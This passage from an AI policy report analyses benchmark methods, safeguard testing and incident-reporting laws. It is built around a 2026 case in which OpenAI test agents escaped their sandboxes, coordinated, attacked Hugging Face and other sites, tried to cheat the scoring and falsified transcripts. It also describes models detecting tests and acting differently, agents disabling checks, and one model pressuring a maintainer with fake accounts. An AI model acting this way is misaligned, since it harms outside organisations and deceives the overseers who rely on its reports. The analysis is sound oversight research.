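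The size of the reporting gap also depends partly on who measured it, because the people who designed the formats decided which fields a good report should have. Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever, and several researchers worked on both, so their similar findings about missing settings don't confirm each other. STREAM's reviewers worked from the companies' own documents and found more information. They gave OpenAI at least partial credit on 11 of 20 criteria for one test, while the developers' records that Reuel and colleagues compared contained no basic settings. The two audits looked for different things, but part of the difference is probably due to information that companies published and nobody copied into a record.

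Agreeing on a format has also been harder than its advocates suggest. Reuel and colleagues compare Evaluation Cards with 15 earlier formats and tools, including *EvalCards*, a separate proposal by Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues (2025). Every Eval Ever may avoid some of this competition, since its converters let people keep their existing formats. Developers of Drupal, a system for running websites, have proposed using the Every Eval Ever schema for their own AI test results, though this is adoption only in the weakest sense.

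None of these formats yet has the leverage over authors that medical journals had. Hugging Face might gain some by refusing to display scores reported without a harness version and settings. This could work on developers of open models, who want people to find their models there, but probably not on companies that sell access to closed models through their own websites. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* asks developers to disclose their settings and offers them a better reproducibility signal in return.

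A fair test of Batzner's prediction would count the same fields in results that developers published before and after February 2026. Reviewers would have to read the original reports, since better converters could otherwise be mistaken for more openness. They should also compare developers who adopted the schema with those who didn't, because disclosure might have risen anyway. Even a clear rise in disclosure would show only that companies were filling in more fields, not that they had changed their practice.

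## Whether AI evaluation and mitigation methods are settled enough to standardize

In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why its leaderboard of open models showed a much lower MMLU score for LLaMA 65B than Meta, the model's developer, had reported. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With the same model and questions, the HELM harness gave a score of 63.7% and lm-eval-harness gave 48.8%. Another open model, Falcon 40B, scored 57.1% on HELM and 52.7% on lm-eval-harness, so it ranked below LLaMA under the first harness and above it under the second.

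The programs used slightly different prompts, but they differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the right answer to a question is B, and the model gives the letter A a probability of 0.20, B 0.30 and some irrelevant word 0.35. MMLU's original code compared only the four letters, so it would pick B and mark the model right. HELM took the most probable token of all, so it would pick the irrelevant word and mark the model wrong. The lm-eval-harness program compared the probabilities of whole answers, each letter together with its text. If the model gives the text after A a probability of 0.5 and the text after B 0.2, then A gets 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 and B gets 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.06, so lm-eval-harness would pick A and also mark the model wrong.

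The maintainers of lm-eval-harness later changed it to follow the original code. A record naming the harness would have let readers see that they shouldn't compare the two scores, as a record did for the two kinds of perplexity. But the scores became comparable only after somebody chose a scoring rule.

### Tools, effort and repeated runs

Newer tests leave evaluators with more choices. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software problems for a model to fix, and companies have run it in many ways. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the problems with a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500, removed the planning tool and turned off extended reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged the score over 25 runs with reasoning on, and for Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 runs, at maximum effort. OpenAI used only 477 problems, and Google averaged 10 runs for Gemini 3.

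The effect of some of these differences on a score is easy to bound. A model that solves 334 of 477 problems scores 70.0%. On all 500 it would score between 66.8% and 71.4%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it could solve. The number of runs matters less, as long as the company reports the average, because extra runs make an average steadier without raising it. Tools and reasoning effort are much harder to correct for, since they change what the model can do. Opus 4.5, for example, scored very differently under two controlling programs.

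Companies can also combine several attempts in different ways. Suppose a model gets five attempts at a problem and has a 30% chance of solving it each time.

| What counts as success | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Average over the five attempts | 30% |
| At least three attempts succeed | 16% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 83% |

None of these is wrong. The 83% is probably more useful to someone worried about an attacker who can keep trying, and the 16% is more useful to a customer who wants dependable work.

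Another laboratory may not be able to reproduce a score even with a complete record of the evaluation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member government body, warns that the same model's abilities may differ materially depending on which company hosts it. Answers also vary from run to run even at a temperature of zero.

### How soon a test stops separating models

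A test is *saturated* when the best models score so close together, and so near the highest score anyone seems able to reach, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured this for 60 text benchmarks, most of which they found in developers' reports or highly cited papers. For each one they took the best model's score, s₁, the fifth-best model's score, s₅, and the number of questions, n, and computed

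SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

saturation index = exp(−[(s₁ − s₅)/SE]²).

SE is a rough estimate of how far apart two scores might be by chance. The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top models is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues call high saturation.

That count depends heavily on what the formula divides by. Ordinary statistics would divide by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. On a 900-question test where the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 88%, their formula gives a high index of 0.77. Dividing by n gives 0.0003, which falls in their lowest category, and the difference between the two models is also significant on a standard test. When they tried dividing by n, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed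 in the same category, although the order from most to least saturated hardly changed. The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are, so it can't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at low scores.

The "nearly half" figure is therefore uncertain, but the comparison between kinds of benchmark is more reliable. Larger tests tended to be less saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, but the difference was modest, and the raw trend was weak enough to be chance. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, against 42.9% of those less than two years old. The figure for the newer benchmarks is more worrying for anyone who wants to write a particular test into a standard. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but the sample included only four private benchmarks, so the study was unlikely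 to detect one. Tests written by experts seemed less saturated than others of the same age.

A saturated test of dangerous knowledge still has some use. If every leading model gets 95% on questions that experts find hard, they probably all have that knowledge. But a company can no longer use the test to show that its next model is no more dangerous than the last.

Tests also become less reliable in other ways. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified problems that models kept failing had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions, and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the relevant code in training. Models also find shortcuts. The network's guidance lists searching for answers online, disabling the checks a program is supposed to pass, and finding a solution file left in the test environment.

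A newer problem is that a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests when it recognizes a test and 90% when it doesn't, and it recognizes four test prompts out of five. The test will show a failure rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, while users will see 10%. Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and the network asks them to report any they find. It adds that a model may recognize a test without writing that it has, and that nobody yet knows how to measure this. A famous shared test is probably easier to recognize than an obscure private one, so standardizing a test could make it worse in this respect.

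### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

A test can separate models clearly and still lack *construct validity*, meaning that its scores are not good evidence about the ability it is meant to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from leading machine learning and language conferences between 2018 and 2024, each introducing a new or substantially changed benchmark. A keyword search reduced the initial 46,114 papers to 2,189, and a language model narrowed these to 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers, excluded those that didn't qualify, and answered a fixed list of questions about each of the rest.

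About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring. Of those definitions, 47.8% were for concepts that have competing definitions or no clear one. Tests of alignment, which measure qualities such as "harmlessness", were often in this group. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

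A test designed for people can mislead when it is used to evaluate a language model. AIME, a mathematics exam for school students, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score doesn't show how well a model will do with awkward numbers, where language models have had more trouble.

Two experts who independently coded the same 46 papers for the review reached moderate agreement, 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also ends in 2024, so it misses most current tests of AI agents. And a paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a valid test. But the low figure for statistics is hard to excuse, because statisticians settled long ago how to calculate a margin of error for a percentage.

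Researchers can check validity partly from the scores themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows two criteria from psychology. Tests meant to measure the same ability should rank models similarly, and their results should match one another more closely than they match the results of tests of other abilities. If three tests of biological danger rank models in three different orders, at least two of them are measuring something else. A common record format would let anybody run this check on published results, which is a point in favour of standardizing formats, but the check can't show that any of the three tests predicts what happens in a laboratory.

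### What the government testers have agreed on

Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, began testing models together in 2024. They used an open model, Llama 3.1 405B, in the first exercise to explore questions of method rather than to produce new findings about safety. Later exercises included tests in several languages and tests of agents.

In July 2026 the network finished its first best-practice document, for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Much of it covers what evaluators should record, such as the model version, the hosting company, the settings, whether safeguards were on, and every change they made to the prompts. That part of the method guidance is close to a reporting format, though it has no fixed fields.

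Some of it settles questions of method. Evaluators should score all models' answers with the same rules and graders. They should check automated graders against human judgments and report the uncertainty in their results. They should also tune their prompts on one set of questions and report the score on another, because the prompts may happen to suit the questions they were tuned on. As a starting point, the network suggests using 2 to 5 questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

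That rule would leave about 25 of Company A's 100 questions on failed experiments for the final score. If the model gets 16 of them right, it scores 64%, with a 95% margin of roughly 19 points either way. The company had said a score below 60% would be reassuring, but 25 questions are too few to distinguish 64% from 60%. The network notes that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. Because a sound rule can still give a useless result on a small test, a standard for procedure may also need to set a minimum test size.

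The network deliberately leaves open the large question of whether to compare models using identical prompts or the prompts that suit each model best. Identical prompts may suit one model better than another, and a poor prompt reveals little about what a model can do. If the prompts are tailored, the comparison depends partly on how much work went into tailoring them for each model. The network says the choice depends on the purpose of the test. That is probably right, but it means a company can report either result and be following best practice.

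The document also does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results, tests of agents or safeguards, or *uplift studies*, which measure how much an AI system improves people's performance at a task. UK AISI reports that the members will work on further practices next, with particular attention to agents.

NIST covers similar ground in more detail in a voluntary draft, AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments until the end of March. The network was still citing the draft in July. In the announcement, NIST describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks readers which of the listed practices are established and which are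 still emerging.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that evaluators should make reliability an objective alongside accuracy. If an agent always fails at the same 20% of its tasks, its users can learn which ones to avoid. They can't do this with an agent that fails at random on one in five attempts at any task, even though both agents have the same average score of 80%.

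A companion publication from NIST, AI 800-3, covers statistics, using results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks. It mainly proposes that evaluators adopt an explicit statistical model of their results. This helps clear up a common confusion about what a precise score measures. Running the same 100 questions fifty times gives a very precise score on those questions, but it gives little information about how the AI model would do on 100 new ones.

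People agree most about cheap automated tests and least about the expensive tests that come closer to actual harm, which would show whether the automated results mean anything. An uplift study, for example, might randomly give one group an AI model and another only web search, then compare how well they carry out a laboratory protocol. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such studies and found problems of method at every stage. The remedies they describe include shared libraries of tasks. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, propose a common framework adapted from medicine, economics and psychology. Official guidance is still in draft. NIST released *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) on 24 November, with comments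 due by 22 February (SI stands for super intelligence).

### Standardizing the test of a safeguard

People use "safeguard standard" to mean either a required filter or a common test of whichever filter a company chooses. Only the common test would still allow competing filters.

GovAI mostly wants a common way to test safeguards. In its report on biological misuse, it complains that there is no agreed way to judge whether a safeguard works, how it compares with another company's, or how much stronger it should become as models improve. Two of its seven recommendations concern comparison. GovAI wants companies to break down their results on the shared benchmarks by type of biological risk and say how often their safeguards block harmless questions. It also wants them to report in a standard way how easily people can get around the safeguards and what the model can then do.

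The breakdown by category matters because an average can hide a weak category. A filter that stops 99% of dangerous requests in four categories and 79% in a fifth has an average of 95%, but an attacker needs only the fifth. The rate of wrongly blocked questions matters because a filter that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Suppose a company receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. Filter X stops 98 of the dangerous ones and blocks 1% of the rest. Filter Y stops 99 and blocks 15%. Choosing Y stops one more dangerous request and blocks about 140,000 more harmless ones. That might be justified if the one request is dangerous enough, but judging this requires both rates.

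A third recommendation is to report on each major way of offering the model, since a company may put different safeguards on its public chatbot and on the version it sells to other businesses. The fourth and fifth are that companies should say in advance how protections will tighten as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker, and report how they reassess a safeguard after new findings. The last two go beyond testing and recommend a particular kind of protection, which is to give vetted researchers wider access with extra oversight to compensate. GovAI argues that stricter safeguards would otherwise hinder legitimate science.

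GovAI admits that current evaluations mostly cover safeguards within the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. Its overall "safeguard levels" are only a sketch. The network's guidance excludes safeguard testing, so the shared benchmarks would have to come before there is much official agreement on how to run them.

The attacks on a fixed list would also become easier to block over time, unlike biology quiz questions, which stay as hard as they were. Once a company has seen a particular trick for getting past its filter, it can block that trick and remain open to a slight variation, so the test would mostly measure whether companies had read the list. A standard might do better to fix the attackers' skill, access and hours, and let them try whatever they like. The results would be noisier, because some attackers are better than others, but the test would be harder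 to prepare for.

### Results before and after protections

Readers could judge safeguards better if companies reported two results for each danger, one without protections and one with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue for this on behalf of the research non-profit FAR.AI. The first result estimates what an attacker could do after getting around the protections or stealing the model. The second says something about how well the protections work. Together they suggest different decisions:

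| | Protected model refuses dangerous requests | Protected model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Unprotected model lacks the dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, perhaps even as an open model | May be safe now, but the protections need work before the next model |
| **Unprotected model has the dangerous ability** | May be safe behind the company's own service, if the company can stop theft and tampering | Not safe to release without stronger protections |

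They illustrated the table with four models from 2024. They had no access to unprotected versions, so they used about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that are dangerous enough to be informative but mild enough that models rarely refuse them. They then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open requests an attacker might make, kept the 39 that a safety filter classified as unsafe, and used an automated grader to judge whether each model complied.

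GPT-4o and o1, both from OpenAI, scored 70–75% on the chemistry test, but GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. Anyone who had seen only the chemistry scores would have judged the two models equally worrying. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with 10–15% of the requests and scored lower on chemistry, at 55% and 45%.

With 39 requests, the 50% figure has a margin of about 16 points, so the gap between GPT-4o and o1 is too large to be explained by chance. The verdicts are less certain because they depend on the limits chosen. If the limit on the chemistry test is 60%, GPT-4o belongs in the worst corner of the table. If it is 80%, all four models pass on chemistry and GPT-4o only needs better protections for the future. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that its limits are arbitrary. Two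 well-chosen fields can give a reader much more information than one, but they don't determine where the limit should be.

Some people object that a company needs only one good argument for safety, so it has no reason to test the filter if the unprotected model can't help with a weapon. Bowen and colleagues reply that the company will need a working filter for a later model and should find out now whether it has one. A more practical objection is that an unprotected version may not exist, because companies often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time. The company would then have to build an unprotected version for the test, and someone could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think ordinary security measures can deal with this risk, though that may be optimistic for the most capable models.

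The two fields would also need definitions. Anthropic described a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, and Meta tested models "without guardrails" that still refused some requests. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, makes much the same distinction between tests of a model's maximum ability and tests of its safeguards. So companies already have a rough common vocabulary. A format could make it more precise by including the unprotected model's refusal rate on the same questions, without requiring anyone to change their test.

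### A common test beside free methods

Reporting a margin of error, keeping the tuning questions separate from the final ones and grading every model by the same rules are all settled enough to require now. Experts hardly dispute these practices, and the low share of benchmark papers that use statistics suggests that leaving them to custom hasn't worked. Most of the content of today's tests should stay open, because nobody knows which questions best predict harm, good tests can stop distinguishing between models within two years, and the tests closest to harm are still experimental. The choice of protections should stay open too, because a mandatory filter would give every attacker the same target.

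As with car emissions, the case for common tests is strongest when somebody has to enforce a limit. The need to compare models is a weaker reason, because one outside evaluator can test them all. In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on a test of turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The companies didn't have to agree on that test first. Outside testing works well for models that anyone can download or rent, but much less well for unprotected versions that only the developer holds.

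One compromise is a small common reference test that every company runs alongside whatever tests it prefers. In the earlier example, Companies A and B scored 64 and 41 on their own biology tests. If both also ran the same 300 reference questions under the same conditions and scored 70 and 69, the 23-point gap probably arose mostly because B's own test was harder. If they scored 70 and 50 instead, A's model would seem to know more. With 300 questions, a difference of less than about 7 points could be chance. If the reference questions cover chemical facts while the companies' tests cover failed experiments, the comparison explains very little about the gap.

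The United States may have begun to do this. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risk that it developed with NIST's AI centre. The test should help government agencies judge how risky a model is, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing models' cyberattack abilities before release. NIST has also started grading models on data that only it holds (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). That programme will begin with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, so it is more an example of how to keep a test secret than a test of danger.

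The designers of a reference test would need to decide in advance when to revise or retire it, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. The body in charge could replace a third of the questions each year and use the rest to connect old scores with new ones. Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for cars since 1997, keeps tightening its tests and dates every rating so that buyers don't compare a new one with an old one. A law could name the body that maintains the reference test and leave the questions and the pass mark to it. If legislators wrote one version of the test and one pass mark into the law, they would risk repeating the EU's experience with the NEDC.

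A common test for knowledge of biology, chemistry and hacking seems worth trying already, because automated tests are cheap and evaluators broadly agree on how to run them. For agents and safeguards, it is probably too early to standardize the questions, but evaluators could agree on the conditions, such as how many hours the attackers get and whether they may see the filter's code. In either case, someone outside the company has to be able to test the model without its protections. Bowen and colleagues found that outside evaluators had mostly tested protected versions, and a common test won't change that unless companies also agree to give access to unprotected ones.

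## AI incident reporting rules and registries in operation

Incident reports record what AI systems have actually done, rather than what tests suggest they might do. In 2026, AI agents being tested at several companies got into other organizations' computers. California and the EU already required the largest developers to report serious incidents. Yet according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published that September, the public heard about these events only from outside researchers, government testers, victims and the companies' own announcements.

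### Lists made from public accounts

The best-known registry is the AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor started in 2018. Anyone can submit a news story or other public account of an event in which an AI system harmed someone or nearly did. Editors decide whether the event is new and, if so, give it a number, so that all reports of the same event share one entry. Research groups have added their own classifications of harms and causes to the entries, much as security teams assign competing severity scores to CVE entries.

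In a note for the AI Incident Database, its founder calls the database the world's standard measure of real-world AI harm and says the OECD built its common reporting framework on the same foundations. But the founder thinks the effort is probably stuck unless companies' legal and engineering departments learn to work together. Volunteers can summarize news reports, but usually only the company's engineers know which model was running and what instructions it had, and the company's lawyers have reasons to keep that private.

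The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds news articles and groups those that seem to describe the same event. Its common reporting framework, published in 2025, has 29 criteria, including the date, the harm, who suffered it and what the system was doing. A government can adopt these criteria and decide for itself which events companies must report. The framework is close to what people who want to standardize formats first are asking for, but it doesn't require anyone to fill it in.

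Both lists depend on publicity, so if entries double in a year, readers can't tell whether AI caused twice as much harm or journalists wrote about it twice as often. An agent that quietly tries to get into a website and fails usually won't appear in either list.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, it requires the largest developers to publish how they look for catastrophic risks and how they respond to "critical safety incidents". Developers must also report those incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the triggers and deadlines in these laws with the EU's.

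| | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Form | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | A public account of harm or near harm | None | Short web form with links to sources | Every accepted entry |
| OECD monitor and framework | Software collects news; governments may adopt the framework | Actual or plausible harm | None | 29 criteria | The monitor's entries |
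| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use | Anonymized yearly totals, from 2027 |
| New York, RAISE Act, from 2027 | The largest developers | Essentially California's | 72 hours | A similar short statement | A yearly report by a new state office |
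| EU, AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The code lists the contents, including the chain of events and the cause | No routine publication |

California's definition covers four kinds of incident. The first is death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, and the second is death or injury after a developer loses control of one. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to bring it out.

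The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. The EU also has a documentation form for general-purpose AI models, but it describes the model rather than incidents.

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report when an AI agent breaks out of a test. In September 2026, six large companies signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits. Outsiders can't easily check federal work on testing because the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier models (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*).

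Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to tell one another privately about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), which says it is unclear how they use the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against treating such sharing as a substitute for incident reporting or response, because each serves a different purpose. For example, warning a competitor may prevent the same problem there, but it doesn't inform regulators that anything went wrong.

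### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software with known flaws. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI invited to investigate. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only days later, when Hugging Face got in touch.

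OpenAI soon made the attack public, and by 22 July was calling it an "unprecedented cyber incident" that it was still investigating (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). By 30 July it had disclosed four more affected services (Abdullahi, 2026, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*).

The earlier activity took much longer to become public. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) traced the first probing of Hugging Face to May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, mentions a Reuters report that agents had hijacked a German website the same month. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found traces from March of agents getting around restrictions, and linked at least some of the activity they studied to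 OpenAI's agents.

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use a web security service to get around restrictions | By 6 March | 23 September | More than six months |
| Agents probe Hugging Face | May | By 17 September | About four months |
| Agents hijack a German website | May | Early September | More than three months |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | About 9–13 July | By 22 July | Less than two weeks |

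A 15-day reporting deadline would hardly have sped up news of the main attack. It might have mattered more for the spring events, since reports of them could have warned other websites what to look for. But when a deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents poorly can fail to notice an incident, never report it, and still comply.

OpenAI noticed part of what was happening. Agents gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and their activity caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day and paused some tests, then let testing restart on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. If the law had required a report of this near miss within 72 hours of 5 July, it would have been due on 8 July, before the attack. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, after it. Even the faster report would have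 helped only if an official had read it at once and had the power to keep the tests paused, and SB 53 gives the state no such power.

### An outside investigation, on the company's terms

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how OpenAI had handled the incident or what it planned to fix, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models. METR says that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits that some of its judgement calls reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

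The investigators still learned things that no short form would have captured. Mission Local described the agents' aim as essentially stealing the answers to a test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Many of their tasks were accidentally impossible (the test's designers estimate 30–40% of the targets), and agents with impossible tasks tended to look for a way around them. This suggests a fairly easy precaution, checking that a task can be solved before giving it to thousands of agents for several days.

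Missing records made the investigation harder. When OpenAI replaced the affected internal system on 6 July, it erased the messages that agents had left there, and METR saw only one agent's transcript from before that date. The agents had also falsified small parts of some later transcripts. There was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that they had misled it.

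### Reportable in Brussels but not in Sacramento

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The office later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out most of California's definition of a reportable incident.

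It is less clear whether the clause on deception applies. Agents falsified some of their own records during a test designed to measure hacking, so a lawyer could argue that this was deception outside a test meant to produce it. But the deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

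Good reporting triggers are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. States settled their definition for AI incidents too quickly. New York and Illinois wrote essentially the same definition into their own laws before anyone had tried it on a real case. This is premature standardization of a registry's trigger rather than a test method, and three legislatures may now have to fix the definition separately.

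OpenAI reported the attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the largest models, though it isn't clear that it had to. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but that guidance isn't binding, and the attack doesn't clearly fit the definition in the law. The AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and, according to Fischer and Presta, opened an investigation. GovAI criticizes EU rules for requiring neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

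Another government received a report of the breach, but California did not, because their reporting triggers differed. California would still not have received a report if both governments had used the OECD's 29 criteria.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He was not a neutral judge, because the governor had vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and Wiener was running for Congress when he said this. The bill would also have required yearly outside audits, which might have made a bigger difference than the reporting rule, because an auditor could have asked in the spring how well OpenAI was monitoring its agents.

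California learned how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents in testing through a law-enforcement inquiry rather than the incident-reporting channel the state had created. The attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in September and sued it on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Stanciuc reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major lab faces.

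### Other companies, and who noticed

Other developers have had similar trouble, as OpenAI says. Mission Local reports that AI systems at Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' live systems, and that SB 53 didn't cover those incidents either. Fischer and Presta say Anthropic published a comprehensive report on its own incidents.

Fischer and Presta also give two examples of slow reporting. A month after OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached an Australian Medicare statistics site, it told the government by writing to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

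The UK government's AI Security Institute also had an incident during testing. Its follow-up (AISI, 2026) describes a July test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt did no real-world harm. It probably would not meet SB 53's definition of an incident because it injured nobody, but it is the kind of near miss that a safety engineer would most want to read about.

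Outsiders found other events that no company had announced. In *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) used public web archives to find two failed attempts to hack government sites and a lot of aggressive probing of others. They found no sign that the agents had reached private information. Transluce, the research lab behind this work, keeps a running log of such findings called *Incident Investigations*. One October entry describes agents that seemed to be searching old newspapers and lists the model and operator as unknown. A law that requires developers to report their own incidents can't do much about an agent that nobody can trace to a developer.

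### Seven recommendations and a slogan

Most of GovAI's seven recommendations correspond to something that went wrong in the Hugging Face case. Two would widen the trigger for reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so the company would no longer decide whether to admit investigators. Better ways to attribute agents would help with cases like the newspaper searches, and a rule on what data developers must preserve might have saved the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July.

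GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. American aviation has had a similar scheme since 1976. Pilots can send confidential reports of their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. GovAI also proposes requiring developers to plan how to fix each failure, have someone check that they fixed it, and share the lessons across the industry.

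Adding near misses would produce a great many reports. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios story that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If a state office received 30,000 reports a year and spent 20 minutes on each, it would need 10,000 hours, or about six full-time staff, which a large state could afford. But if it investigated 1% of them as thoroughly as METR did, at up to 18 person-days on site each, it would need about 25 more investigators. A rule on near misses therefore needs a way to sort reports by severity, or the important ones will go unread.

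*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes a dilemma for legislators, who may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to avoid this dilemma by producing evidence. It relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the results, and it gives government bodies a way to check the claims. Because SB 53 standardizes disclosure but leaves methods open, it is the clearest official version of the position that formats and registries should come first.

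The argument is good, but in the Hugging Face case California relied on trust with little verification. The state received no report to check, and the outside investigators worked under terms OpenAI had set. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues do say that California must ensure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and that the state needs a stronger system of outside assessment. They also warn that early choices about how to carry out the law will shape it for years, as the copying of California's definition already shows.

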